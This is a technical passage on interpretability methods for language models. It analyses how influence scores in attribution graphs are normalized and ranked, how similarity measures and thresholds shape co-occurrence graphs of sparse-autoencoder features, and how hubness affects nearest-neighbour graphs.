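The algorithm starts from the edge weights $A_{s \to t}$. It takes their absolute values and divides each one by the sum of all absolute weights that enter the same target:

$$A_{ts} = \frac{|A_{s \to t}|}{\sum_k |A_{k \to t}|}.$$

The first index is the target, so each row of the matrix $A$ lists the inputs of one node. The row of a feature or an output sums to 1. Embeddings and error nodes have no inputs, so their rows contain only zeros.

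The entry $A_{ts}$ is the share of $t$'s input that comes directly from $s$. Squaring the matrix gives the paths with two edges, because $(A^2)_{ts} = \sum_u A_{tu}A_{us}$ multiplies the shares along each route through an intermediate node $u$ and adds up the routes. The algorithm does this for every path length:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. To check the closed form, multiply $I + A + A^2 + \dots$ by $I - A$. Everything cancels except $I$.

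*SCAN* (2026), a method for editing the knowledge stored in a model, also adds up powers of an attribution matrix, and gives a closed form for the sum when the matrix's norm is below 1. The influence score's matrix doesn't meet that condition under one common norm, the largest row sum, which is exactly 1. The score doesn't need the condition, because in a graph without loops the sum has only finitely many nonzero terms.

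The last step weights each output token $t$ by the probability $p_t$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{infl}(s) = \sum_t p_t B_{ts}.$$

By default, the library that Hanna and colleagues describe includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer cover 95% of the probability.

The text of Ameisen and colleagues' paper averages the rows of $B$ that belong to the outputs, as the formula above does, but their pseudocode multiplies $B$ by the output probabilities from the right, which picks out the outputs' columns. With targets as rows, those columns contain the outputs' effects on other nodes. Outputs have no outgoing edges, so copying the pseudocode literally would give every node a score of zero.

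The formulas in *DifFRACT* agree with the text. They use sources as rows, normalize the columns and read off the target's column, which is the same calculation transposed. Using sources as rows but still normalizing the rows would be a less obvious mistake. The program would run without an error, but it would divide each node's outgoing weights by their sum instead of doing this for its incoming weights.

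### Relation to Katz centrality and PageRank

Like the influence score, Katz centrality with $\beta = 1$ adds up paths of every length without discounting longer ones. But Katz centrality gives every node a base score and doesn't normalize the edges. The influence score gives a base score only to the outputs, follows edges backward from them, and multiplies the normalized edge weights along each path.

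PageRank is closer. Suppose the arrows point backwards, the edges carry the shares $A_{ts}$, and the random jumps land only on outputs, in proportion to their probabilities. The PageRank equation then becomes

$$q_s = \alpha \sum_t q_t A_{ts} + (1-\alpha)\,p_s.$$

Dividing $q_s$ by $1-\alpha$ and letting $\alpha$ approach 1 gives $p_s + \text{infl}(s)$. The first term is zero for every node that isn't an output, which leaves the influence score. The influence score is therefore a reversed PageRank without damping. A graph without loops doesn't need damping because every walk must end, whereas on the web a surfer could follow links in a circle forever.

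### A random walk from the output

Like PageRank, the score can be understood through a random walk. The walker starts at an output, chosen according to the output probabilities. At each node, it steps back to one of the node's inputs with a probability equal to that input's share. The walk ends at an embedding or an error node, since neither has inputs.

The chance that a walker who starts at $t$ is at $s$ after $k$ steps is $(A^k)_{ts}$. Adding this up over all $k$ gives the expected number of visits to $s$. Without loops the walker can visit a node only once, so the expected number of visits equals the probability of a visit. A node's influence score is therefore the chance that the walker passes through it. (If the output probabilities add up to less than 1, all scores shrink by the same factor.)

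Every walk ends at an embedding or error node, so the scores of these nodes add up to 1. The scores of all nodes add up to the average number of steps in a walk, because each step adds one visit. This average depends on the type of transcoder. On one prompt about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from the embeddings to the output had 2.3 steps with a cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

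As a result, keeping 80% of the total influence, the usual cutoff for nodes, is different from keeping 80% of the logit. Suppose a logit of 10 receives 6 from the last of four features in a chain and 4 from a separate feature $g$, and the chain and $g$ both get all their input from one embedding. The embedding scores 1, each feature in the chain 0.6, and $g$ 0.4, for a total of 3.8. A rule that keeps the highest-scoring nodes until they hold at least 80% of the total would keep the embedding and the chain, which hold 89%, and drop $g$, which contributes 40% of the logit. The chain's share is so large because the total counts its 0.6 four times, once for each feature. Ameisen and colleagues say that their thresholds correspond to a percentage of lost influence only "very roughly speaking".

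The score also favours early layers. If all six forward edges in the four-node graph have equal weight, a walk from the last node passes through the third node with probability 1/3, the second with probability 1/2, and the first with probability 1. Similarly, if an 18-layer model has equally many nodes in every layer and among the embeddings, and all possible edges have equal weight, the walk passes through layer $\ell$ with probability $1/(\ell+1)$. A feature in layer 1 then scores 9.5 times as high as one in layer 18. Real weights are far from equal, and error nodes counteract this bias by ending many walks before they reach the early layers. Still, a high score for an early feature is weaker evidence of importance than the same score for a late one.

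### Absolute values and cancellation

Circuit tracing takes absolute values because the walk requires probabilities, which can't be negative. This causes problems when inputs cancel.

If a feature has inputs of +10, −10 and +1, its net input is 1, so it is weakly active. The absolute values add up to 21, which gives the inputs shares of 0.476, 0.476 and 0.048. The third input has the smallest share, although it equals the whole net input. Without the two large inputs, its share would be 1. Every node that acts through the third input loses credit in the same proportion.

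The signed alternative divides each input by the net of 1, which gives shares of 10, −10 and 1. If the third input were 0.1, the first two shares would jump to 100 and −100, although those two inputs had not changed. If the inputs cancelled exactly, the shares would be undefined. Large signed shares also mispredict the effects of ablation. A share of 10 implies that removing the +10 input would lower the feature's activity by ten times its current value, but activity can't go below zero, so the feature switches off. Removing the +1 input also switches it off, yet the first input's share is ten times the third's under both methods.

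Ameisen and colleagues mention a third option, setting negative weights to zero. The shares in the example would then be 0.909, 0 and 0.091. This removes the −10 from the ranking, along with any node that matters only because it inhibits the feature.

The main argument for absolute values is that signed sums can hide two strong mechanisms that oppose each other. *DifFRACT* makes this point about merging the copies of a feature at different positions. If a feature raises the target's value at one position and lowers it at another, its merged edge is small because merging adds signed weights. *DifFRACT* therefore expands its graphs before merging, since a source whose effects cancelled would otherwise never enter the graph. But pruning comes after merging, and it takes the absolute value of a sum that may already have cancelled. The absolute values in the influence score thus prevent cancellation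 only between nodes that are still separate when the score is computed. On the graphs that *DifFRACT* examined, cancellation between positions did not appear to be the limiting factor.

The choice between signed and absolute values also arises in other graph methods. *Community Detection on Model Explanation Graphs for Explainable AI* (2025), which builds graphs from attributions to a model's input variables, offers both options. According to the paper, signed values show whether variables support or oppose each other, while absolute values show only that they are active together.

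Dropping the sign can also make comparisons between models misleading. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) ranks individual weights in an eight-layer model by absolute attribution, then compares the top ten between a dense and a sparse version of the model on nine tasks. It warns that this ranking can select connections whose effects have opposite signs. Two models could therefore seem to share an important connection that raises the output in one and lowers it in the other.

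With several output tokens, a feature can also collect influence from an output that it suppresses. For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found basketball features with positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Counting both kinds of edge toward the influence score is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the model chose one sport over another, since suppressing the alternative helps, but it is misleading if someone reads the score as support for the listed outputs. Hanna and colleagues' library can also trace the difference between two logits, which captures the comparison directly. Lindsey and colleagues say it is still an open question how to identify the suppressive edges that mattered.

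### Normalizing by inputs or outputs

Dividing by the inputs has a stronger justification than convenience. Take a path from $s$ through $u$ to $t$. Its two edges have the weights $a_s w_{s \to u}$ and $a_u w_{u \to t}$, so multiplying them gives

$$a_s\, w_{s \to u}\, a_u\, w_{u \to t}.$$

Along this path, $s$ contributes $a_s w_{s \to u} w_{u \to t}$ to $t$. The product of the raw weights has an extra factor of $a_u$, the activation of the middle feature, so without normalization, paths through highly active features would receive too much credit.

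Dividing the first edge by the total input of $u$ removes the extra factor if that total equals $a_u$. The two are equal when all inputs are positive and nothing else, such as a constant bias, adds to the activation. If this holds for every node, the influence score is exactly the fraction of the output that passes through a node. It doesn't hold when some inputs are negative, because the sum of the absolute values is larger than the activation.

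If each edge weight were instead divided by the total weight of its source's outgoing edges, the same formula would give a useless ranking. Each feature's outgoing weights would sum to 1, so a random walk that followed them from any feature would end at an output, since only outputs have no outgoing edges. With a single output, every feature would therefore score 1. To get a ranking, the walk would have to start at the embeddings, and the score would be how often it passes through each node on the way to the output. This score measures how much of the input's activity reaches a node, regardless of how much the node affects the output.

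A small graph shows how much the choice matters. An embedding $X$ sends 5 to feature $P$, 1 to $Q$ and 15 to $R$. Feature $P$ sends another 5 to $R$, and $Q$ sends 1 to $S$. The output receives +6 from $R$, +4 from $S$ and −5 from $Q$, so its net value is 5.

| Feature | Influence score | Signed total effect | Normalized by outputs, walking forward from $X$ | Absolute weights, not normalized | Direct effect only |
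|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P$ | 0.10 | +1.5 | 0.24 | 30 | 0 |
| $Q$ | 0.60 | −1 | 0.05 | 9 | −5 |
| $R$ | 0.40 | +6 | 0.95 | 6 | +6 |
| $S$ | 0.27 | +4 | 0.01 | 4 | +4 |

The absolute weights that enter the output sum to 15, so the influence score of $R$ is 6/15 and that of $S$ is 4/15. Feature $Q$ scores 9/15, with 5/15 from its direct edge and 4/15 because it supplies all the input of $S$. This puts it first, although its net effect is the smallest of the four. Setting $Q$ to zero would remove its −5 but also switch off $S$ and its +4, so the output would rise by only 1. Someone mapping the computation would want to see $Q$ because it takes part in two strong mechanisms, but someone looking for a single feature to change the output should choose $R$.

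Setting negative weights to zero would rank $R$ first with a score of 0.6, followed by $Q$ and $S$ with 0.4 each and $P$ with 0.15. $Q$'s score would still include its positive effect on the output through $S$, but not its direct suppression of the output.

Without normalization, $P$ scores 5 × 6 = 30 and ranks first. Its true contribution is 30 / 20 = 1.5, where 20 is the activation of $R$. Longer paths multiply in more activations, so the top-ranked features would mostly be those upstream of very active ones.

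The values in the column of signed total effects are in units of the logit, unlike influence scores. In *ADAG* (2026), which builds attribution graphs from neurons, the signed attributions of all residual-stream activations in any one layer add up exactly to the output logit. We can therefore calculate what part of the logit a set of activations in that layer accounts for, which we can't do with influence scores because they don't add up to the logit.

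Direct effects are the simplest choice and need no normalization when there is only one output. But they miss $P$ entirely and give $Q$ a score of −5, although its total effect is −1. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* shows that indirect paths can matter in real models. In the larger models tested, features for a planned word such as "accountant" help the model choose "an" over "a". Changing these features affected the choice of article much less when all other features were frozen, so that only direct effects remained. Ameisen and colleagues also found that influence scores predicted the effects of ablation better than direct edges did.

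Different steps of the same method can normalize differently. *DifFRACT* prunes with input shares at every step of a path, but when it chooses which feature to expand next, it uses the raw size of the first edge and shares only for the rest of the path. Suppose that one feature adds 5 to a target with a total input of 100, another adds 0.5 to a target with a total input of 1, and both targets have equal influence on the output. The expansion rule scores the first feature ten times as high as the second, while the pruning rule would score it a tenth as high. A feature with a large share of a weakly active target may therefore not be expanded before the computing budget runs out.

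### What error nodes absorb

The normalization counts error nodes like any other input. If half of a feature's absolute input comes from errors, half of the walkers that reach the feature move to an error node and stop. The earlier features that produced the error's contribution in the real model get no credit for it, because the graph doesn't connect them to the error node. Early features lose the most, since walkers have more chances to stop before reaching them.

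The total influence of the embeddings, which Ameisen and colleagues call the replacement score, is the chance that the walk ends at an embedding. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", it was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with separate transcoders for each layer. In the second graph, 63% of walks ended at an error node, so the ranking of early features depends on a minority of the walks. In a more extreme case, a request for malware in scrambled spelling, almost all nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and the graph could not be used to trace where the model's refusal came from.

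After pruning, error nodes in *DifFRACT* supplied on average 3.5% of the direct input to target features in the text part of the model, but 30.1% for those in the image part. These percentages are signed shares, not influence scores, but they show that the same method can explain one kind of feature almost completely and another only about half.

Some of what error nodes contain is unrelated to the transcoder. When *DifFRACT* runs out of budget, it combines the features it has not expanded into separate "truncation-error" nodes. It never prunes error nodes, because dropping them would hide how much the graph leaves unexplained. Similarly, when Lindsey and colleagues evaluate a pruned graph, they add the output of each removed node to the error node at the same layer and position.

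Both procedures add signed weights before taking absolute values, which can change the shares of the remaining nodes. Suppose a target receives +10 from one feature and +5 and −5 from two others in the same layer and position, with no other error there. The first feature has a share of 0.5. If the other two move into the error node, their effects cancel and the first feature's share rises to 1. The target now looks fully explained by one feature, even though the other two still affect it in opposite directions.

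### Split features and supernodes

Each influence score applies to a single node, but a concept may be spread over several. Suppose the only feature for one concept has an influence of 0.6, and a feature for another concept has 0.4. If a larger transcoder represents the first concept with six features that share its role equally, each gets 0.1, and the second concept's feature ranks first even though the underlying model has not changed.

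Such splitting is common. On the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. All three had positive edges to the same later nodes, because it only mattered that the word starts with D. They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Features seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew, so scores from transcoders of different sizes are hard to compare.

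It is sometimes unclear whether the transcoder has split a concept. When a model must rhyme with "bent", Lindsey and colleagues observe features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and "-es", alongside features for the rhyme itself. The separate scores are informative if the model combines several rough rules, but if the transcoder has divided one rule into pieces, they understate its importance.

Repetition across layers has the opposite effect, because features that pass a signal along in a chain can each get the full score, while features that act side by side divide it. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders gave a path of length 7 made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder reduced this path to features in layer 1. A concept that a model only carries from layer to layer can thus take up many places near the top of the ranking with per-layer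 transcoders and few with a cross-layer transcoder.

The usual remedy is to group related features into a supernode. Ameisen and colleagues compute the edge from a source group to a target group as

$$\frac{\sum_{t} e_t \sum_{s} A'_{ts}}{\sum_{t} e_t},$$

where $s$ and $t$ run over the members of the two groups, $A'_{ts}$ is the edge weight between two members, and $e_t$ is the fraction of $t$'s input that comes from outside its own group. The formula adds up the edges from all source members, which restores what splitting took away. It then averages over the target members, giving more weight to those that receive more of their input from outside.

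Adding up the influence scores of a group's members gives the group's influence only if no member feeds another. In the earlier example, the four features in the chain have a combined score of 2.4, but the walker has only a 0.6 probability of passing through the chain. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* avoids this problem by measuring the proportion of the total flow from inputs to outputs that passes through the planning features as a group. This proportion was larger when models correctly chose "an", the rarer article, than when they failed to. It was never large, probably because much of the flow goes through features that promote "a" and "an" alike. Such features can have high influence without explaining the choice between the two articles.

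In the workflow that Hanna and colleagues describe, users also group nodes only after pruning the graph. A concept with a total influence of 0.3 may be spread over thirty features with 0.01 each. If the cutoff is above 0.01, pruning removes them all and leaves nothing to group. Choosing the groups also takes judgement. Ameisen and colleagues tried clustering features automatically by similar output directions or similar edges, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. They grouped features by hand instead, which is slow and, they say, probably loses information.

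## How frequency and similarity measures shape co-occurrence graphs

The edges of a co-occurrence graph begin as counts of how often two features are active together, unlike those of an attribution graph. Frequent features have high counts by chance, so researchers usually convert the counts into a similarity measure before drawing the graph. The measures correct for frequency in different ways, and some replace a bias towards common features with a bias towards rare ones.

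### Why frequent features co-occur with everything

Suppose that a text has $N$ tokens, feature $i$ is active on $n_i$ of them, and features $i$ and $j$ are active together on $n_{ij}$. If the two features are unrelated, chance predicts

$$E_{ij} = \frac{n_i n_j}{N}$$

meetings. A feature that is active on half of all tokens will meet any unrelated feature on about half of that feature's tokens. Even if the other feature is active on only ten tokens, the two have a 99.9% chance of meeting at least once. For a feature active on 1% of tokens, that chance is about 10%. If the graph has an edge between any two features that ever meet, the common feature will have an edge to almost every other feature.

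Strength follows frequency even more closely. Each time feature $i$ is active, it gains one unit of edge weight for every other feature that is active on the same token. Its strength is therefore

$$s_i = n_i(\bar{k}_i - 1),$$

where $\bar{k}_i$ is the average number of active features on those tokens, including $i$ itself. One common design, the TopK SAE, keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each input, so $\bar{k}_i$ equals $k$ for every feature. With $k = 64$, the setting in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, every feature's strength in a raw-count graph would be 63 times its frequency, whatever concept it represents. A ranking by strength would simply be a ranking by frequency. A random walk on the graph would give the same ranking, because strength alone determines how often the walker visits each node.

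This match is exact only if the graph includes all the features. In SAEs where the number of active features varies between tokens, features that appear on tokens with many other active features gain some extra strength.

### What each similarity measure favours

Conditional probability is the share of one feature's tokens on which the other is also active, so its value can change when the two features are swapped. Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens with both features by the number with at least one. Cosine similarity divides the number with both by the geometric mean of the two features' token counts. Phi is the Pearson correlation between two lists of zeros and ones that mark where each feature is active. Lift is the number of tokens with both features divided by the number expected by chance, and pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift.

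The table applies these measures to a 10,000-token text. Features $c$ and $d$ are active on 5,000 tokens each, $a$ and $b$ on 100 each, and $r$ and $s$ on two each.

| Measure | Formula | $c$ and $a$ | $c$ and $d$ | $a$ and $b$ | $r$ and $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw count | $n_{ij}$ | 50 | 2,500 | 40 | 1 |
| Conditional probability | $n_{ij}/n_j$ | 0.5 given $a$, 0.01 given $c$ | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
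| Jaccard | $\dfrac{n_{ij}}{n_i+n_j-n_{ij}}$ | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Cosine | $\dfrac{n_{ij}}{\sqrt{n_i n_j}}$ | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Phi | $\dfrac{N n_{ij}-n_i n_j}{\sqrt{n_i n_j(N-n_i)(N-n_j)}}$ | 0 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Lift | $\dfrac{N n_{ij}}{n_i n_j}$ | 1 | 1 | 40 | 2,500 |
| PMI | $\log_2(\text{lift})$ | 0 | 0 | 5.3 | 11.3 |

Raw counts rank the common feature $c$ as the closest partner of $a$, with 50 co-occurrences against 40 for $b$. But if the features occurred independently, we would expect $a$ to co-occur 50 times with $c$ and only once with $b$. Jaccard similarity ranks $b$ first, with 0.25 for $a$ and $b$ and 0.01 for $a$ and $c$. Lift, the ratio of observed to expected co-occurrences, also ranks $b$ first, with 40 against 1.

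Jaccard and cosine correct for frequency only when a common feature is paired with a rare one. The two common features $c$ and $d$ are also unrelated, yet both measures score them above $a$ and $b$. Van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?*, discuss this choice for scientometrics, the study of scientific literature through counts of shared citations, authors and words. They distinguish set-theoretic measures, which include Jaccard and cosine, from probabilistic measures, which compare the observed count with the count expected by chance. They conclude that only probabilistic measures are appropriate for correcting for frequency, and recommend the association strength, $n_{ij}/(n_i n_j)$. This is lift without the constant factor $N$, so it ranks pairs in the same order.

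Lift has the opposite bias. Features $r$ and $s$ co-occurred once, and their lift is 2,500. A graph of SAE features can easily contain many such pairs. Among 1,000 unrelated features that are active twice each, there are 499,500 pairs, and about 200 of them will co-occur at least once by chance. Lift would make each of these accidental edges more than 60 times as strong as the edge between $a$ and $b$. Phi limits the damage because it can't exceed 1, but it still ranks $r$ and $s$ first. The evidence for $a$ and $b$ is much stronger, because 40 co-occurrences between unrelated features that rare would practically never happen, while a pair like $r$ and $s$ has a 1 in 2,500 chance of co-occurring. A researcher can use a significance test or a minimum number of co-occurrences to decide which edges to keep, and use lift only to weight them.

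A low similarity score can also result from rarity. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares the features of a new type of SAE with those of a standard one, and counts a feature as novel if its Jaccard similarity with every standard feature is below 0.1. As a control, it draws 20 random sets of inputs for each feature, each the same size as the set that activates the feature. These random sets routinely fell below 0.1 too, so rarity accounts for part of the apparent novelty. The real features still overlapped with standard features more than the random sets did. The same kind of null model would suit co-occurrence graphs because it keeps each feature's frequency and randomizes only which inputs activate it.

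Correcting for frequency can also hide real relations between general and specific features. If $c$ were active on all 100 of $a$'s tokens, $c$ might represent sport and $a$ tennis, but their Jaccard similarity would be only 0.02, their phi 0.10 and their lift 2. Only the conditional probability of $c$ given $a$ would reach its maximum of 1. Jaccard also prevents a general feature from having strong edges to many specific features that never appear together. Each specific feature covers a separate part of the general feature's tokens, so the similarities sum to at most 1. With ten specific features, at least one edge must be 0.1 or weaker.

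*Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* summarizes a 2024 result by Clarke and colleagues, who built Jaccard graphs of SAE features and found hub-and-spoke patterns, in which one feature connects to many others. A high Jaccard cutoff would remove such a pattern if the spoke features never occur together, so the number of spokes depends on the cutoff as well as on the model.

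Another mistake is to normalize twice. A researcher who has the full table of co-occurrence counts may treat each feature's row as a vector and compute the cosine between rows. Zhou and Leydesdorff (2015), in *The Normalization of Occurrence and Co-occurrence Matrices in Bibliometrics*, warn that this overestimates similarity. They prove that dividing each count by $\sqrt{n_i n_j}$ already gives the cosine between the original lists of occurrences. In the example, if the table contains only $a$, $b$ and $c$, with each feature's frequency on the diagonal, and $c$ also co-occurs with $b$ 50 times, the cosine between the rows of $a$ and $c$ is 0.43 instead of 0.07, although the two features co-occur only as often as chance predicts. Comparing rows can be useful for finding features that co-occur with similar sets of other features, but it does not measure how often two features co-occur with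 each other.

### How SAE studies build their graphs

Studies of SAE features combine a similarity measure with several other rules, each of which changes the distribution of degrees, starting with the rule for when a feature counts as present. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* sets each feature's threshold from the distribution of that feature's own scores across sentences, with safeguards for rare features. If the threshold were the 95th percentile for every feature, all features would be present in about 5% of sentences, and frequency differences would disappear before the researcher chose a similarity measure. Thresholds that only partly follow this pattern would shrink the differences without removing them. But with per-feature thresholds, a broad feature counts as present only where it is unusually strong, so the graph can't show how widely the model uses it.

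Co-occurrence also depends on the size of the text unit. A feature that is active on a random 1% of tokens appears in about 18% of 20-token sentences, 63% of 100-token paragraphs and nearly every chapter. As the units grow, most features co-occur with most others, and differences in degree shrink. This happens more slowly with real features because they cluster in particular passages. The study built graphs for sentences, paragraphs, subchapters and chapters of a biology textbook, and found that sentences and paragraphs best recovered the book's structure.

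The study also removes generic features before it counts anything. It compares a feature's activity in the biology textbook with its activity in a history and a geology textbook, drops features with very little activity, and has a language model review a shortlist of 30,000. The graph therefore can't have a punctuation feature as its hub. But the filter also selects for features that concentrate in particular chapters, so the graph would recover some of the chapter structure even if the edges added little.

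*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* draws an edge from a general feature to a specific one if the general feature is active on at least 90% of the specific feature's inputs, with each input weighted by the specific feature's activation. Without this weighting, the general feature would have to be at least 0.9 times as frequent as the specific one, so edges run mostly from common to rare features. For a TopK SAE trained on image embeddings, the graph had about 2,120 nodes and 3,011 edges, all starting from about 225 of the nodes. A ranking by out-degree would favour general features because of how the edges are defined.

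A cutoff of 0.9 excludes most but not all chance edges. The rarest features in the graph can be active on as few as 20 inputs, and an unrelated feature active on 80% of all inputs would be active on at least 18 of those 20 about a fifth of the time. After applying the cutoff, the study prunes families with fewer than five descendants below their top node. It then removes any feature whose children make up 5% or more of all features, on the grounds that such nodes are often noisy and always active. With 6,144 features, no node can have more than 307 children. Finally, it deletes direct edges that duplicate a longer path. These rules limit both ends of the degree distribution. The study's comparison between types of SAE stayed much the same with different cutoffs and without the pruning steps. However, that comparison used averages over the whole graph, which could remain stable while the ranking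 of individual features changed.

In an earlier study, *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used a much lower cutoff. They looked for families of related features in SAEs trained on embeddings of astronomy and machine-learning abstracts. They divided each co-occurrence count by a feature's frequency and kept values above 0.1. A feature active on more than 10% of the abstracts would tend to pass this cutoff even with unrelated features. They then built a maximum spanning tree, which connects the features through their strongest edges without forming loops. A tree with $n$ nodes always has $n-1$ edges, so its average degree is just under 2 for any data. They pointed each edge from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one, then removed the parents and rebuilt the tree so that smaller families could emerge.

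O'Neill and colleagues report that child features co-occurred with their parent more often than with one another, with a median ratio of about 11 in the smallest astronomy SAE. But this ratio uses raw counts, so a parent 11 times as frequent as its children would produce it by chance. Calculating the ratio with lift would show how much of it reflects a real association.

Minimum counts remove unreliable edges between rare features, but a minimum for each feature is less effective than a minimum for each pair. Two features that are each active on 20 of 500,000 inputs have a lift of 1,250 if they co-occur once by chance. Requiring three co-occurrences would eliminate nearly all such edges. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, which builds a separate graph of tokens for each feature, requires three co-occurrences for an edge and at least five strong activations for a feature. It uses at most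 200 activations per feature so that very frequent features don't have far more data than others. Still, three co-occurrences are harder to reach with five activations than with 200, so the graphs of frequent features will tend to have more edges.

That study also keeps only features active on between 0.1% and 98% of tokens, and reports that other limits barely changed its clusters. This was a weak test, because it started from the 2,048 features already selected and even the strictest limits removed only 35 of them. Better evidence about frequency comes from another comparison in the paper, in which clusters based on how often each token appeared matched simple token types, such as words and punctuation, better than clusters based on the graphs did (a score of 0.854 against 0.760). Frequency alone contained most of the information that the token-type comparison could detect, though the graphs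 revealed a group of alphabetic features that a comparison of SAE decoder vectors missed.

The type of SAE also changes the graph. In the hierarchy study, the matching-pursuit SAE from *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) normally produces an empty graph. Another type of SAE gave a graph with 3,341 nodes on the same image embeddings. Matching pursuit selects the feature that best matches the input, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. The remainder is at a right angle to the feature just selected, so a second feature with a similar direction has little left to match. An empty or sparse graph may therefore reflect how the SAE selects features, even if the model represents the concepts as related.

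### Hubs in nearest-neighbour graphs

A similarity graph usually has too many edges to read, so it is common to keep only each node's $k$ strongest neighbours. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* does this and then makes the edges symmetric. If an edge stays whenever either feature is among the other's $k$ strongest neighbours, every feature has at least $k$ edges, but a feature that is a strong neighbour of many others can have far more.

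Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, show that high-dimensional data naturally contain points that are among the nearest neighbours of unusually many others, an effect they call hubness. They generated 10,000 random points, counted how often each was among the five nearest neighbours of another, and measured the skewness of these counts. Skewness is zero for a symmetric distribution and large when a few points have very high counts. For normally distributed points and Euclidean distance, it was 0.12 in three dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. Across 50 real data sets, skewness also tended to rise with the number of dimensions (rank correlation 0.62).

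Some points appear on many nearest-neighbour lists because they lie near the centre of the data. A point's average squared distance to the other points equals its squared distance to the centre plus a constant, so central points are closer to the others on average. In high dimensions, distances become nearly equal, and even this small advantage can put a central point on many lists. The effect was absent for one combination, normally distributed data with cosine distance, so it depends on the measure as well as the data. The data sets did not include SAE features, so the size of the effect for them is uncertain. It is a plausible concern for graphs that compare features' directions or text descriptions as high-dimensional vectors.

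In a co-occurrence graph, the rule can produce hubs for a simpler reason: every feature must choose $k$ neighbours, even if it is unrelated to all the others. With raw counts, unrelated features would all tend to choose the same $k$ most frequent features. Jaccard similarity does not fully prevent this. For unrelated features that are active on shares $f_i$ and $f_j$ of the tokens, its expected value is roughly

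$$J_{ij} = \frac{1}{1/f_i + 1/f_j - 1},$$

which rises with the frequency of either one. A feature active on 1% of tokens would have a similarity of about 0.010 with an unrelated feature active on half of them, but only 0.005 with one as rare as itself. On a large text, the common feature would win the place. On a text of only 10,000 tokens, four chance meetings with another rare feature would give 0.020, so accidents would often decide instead.

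One solution is to keep an edge only if each feature is among the other's top $k$ neighbors. *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs* applies this rule to a separate graph of the features' text descriptions and reports that it removes many one-sided connections to hubs. The rule also limits every feature to $k$ edges, so it removes any real hubs too, and many nodes may tie for the highest degree.

A graph can also connect all pairs whose similarity exceeds a fixed cutoff. Radovanović and colleagues note that hubness does not occur in graphs that connect all points within a fixed distance. But with a fixed cutoff, a feature's degree can depend on how many similar features exist, much as a brain region can look like a hub because it belongs to a large community. Thresholding correlations can itself create hubs.

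### The case for keeping frequent features

Many of these rules treat very frequent features as clutter. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that frequent features often have a function in the model. They call a feature dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether dense features are a by-product of SAE training, they identified the directions these features span in layer 25 of the language model Gemma 2 2B, set the activity in those directions to zero, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense features than the original. Removing the directions of equally many non-dense features did not have this effect, which suggests that dense features come from the model's own activity.

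Some dense features track a token's position in its sentence, paragraph or text. Others promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter. For one such feature, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens began with R. Another group affects how confident the model is. Removing the direction of one pair of these features lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, concentrating more probability on fewer tokens. Freezing the model's normalization step made this effect much smaller, which suggests that the direction acts largely through normalization. Some features in the same group had a negligible effect, so high frequency alone doesn't show that a feature matters.

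Whether to include dense features depends on the purpose of the graph. A feature that tracks sentence position is a distraction in a map of topics in a biology textbook, but removing it from an account of how the model predicts the next token would leave out part of the computation. Researchers who keep dense features can prevent them from dominating the ranking by comparing each one with features of similar frequency or with a null model that preserves frequency.

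A co-occurrence graph may represent dense features poorly. Sun and colleagues found some dense features in the middle layers that seem to stand for different ideas in different texts. In one text, a pair of them seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, healthcare from a press conference. Steering the model towards one feature of a pair often moved its text towards the idea the feature had accompanied in that context. A language model then judged the results against examples. For the pairs that responded best, it called 2% to 5% of the results unclear when the examples came from the same context, and 53% to 80% when they came from other contexts. A graph built from a whole corpus would combine a feature's different uses into one node with many weak edges, while a separate graph for each text might keep them apart.

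Dense features also tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions, each representing one side of the same line. The two features in a pair should rarely be active together. If each is active on 4,000 of 10,000 tokens but never on the same token, their co-occurrence count, Jaccard similarity, cosine and lift are all zero, while phi is −0.67. A graph that keeps only positive similarities would have no edge between them, even though they represent the same line in the model.

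## Simulations of missing, false and thresholded edges

Similarity cutoffs remove edges from co-occurrence graphs, and pruning removes them from attribution graphs. Both kinds of graph can also contain false edges, for example from chance co-occurrences. To study the effect of these errors, network researchers start with a fully known graph, add or remove edges, and recompute the centrality scores. Most of these simulations choose the edges at random. Pruning does not, so the results apply to it only in part.

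### How to compare two rankings

The result of a simulation can depend on how the researcher compares the scores before and after the damage. Four measures are common:

- Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves, so a few hubs with very large scores can dominate it.
- Kendall's tau compares the order of the nodes. It is the share of node pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The version called tau-b also adjusts for ties.
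- Sensitivity, which Martin and Niemeyer (2017) define in *Estimating the sensitivity of centrality measures w.r.t. measurement errors*, is the chance that a random pair of nodes keeps its order, leaving out ties. Despite the name, a high value means a reliable ranking. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.
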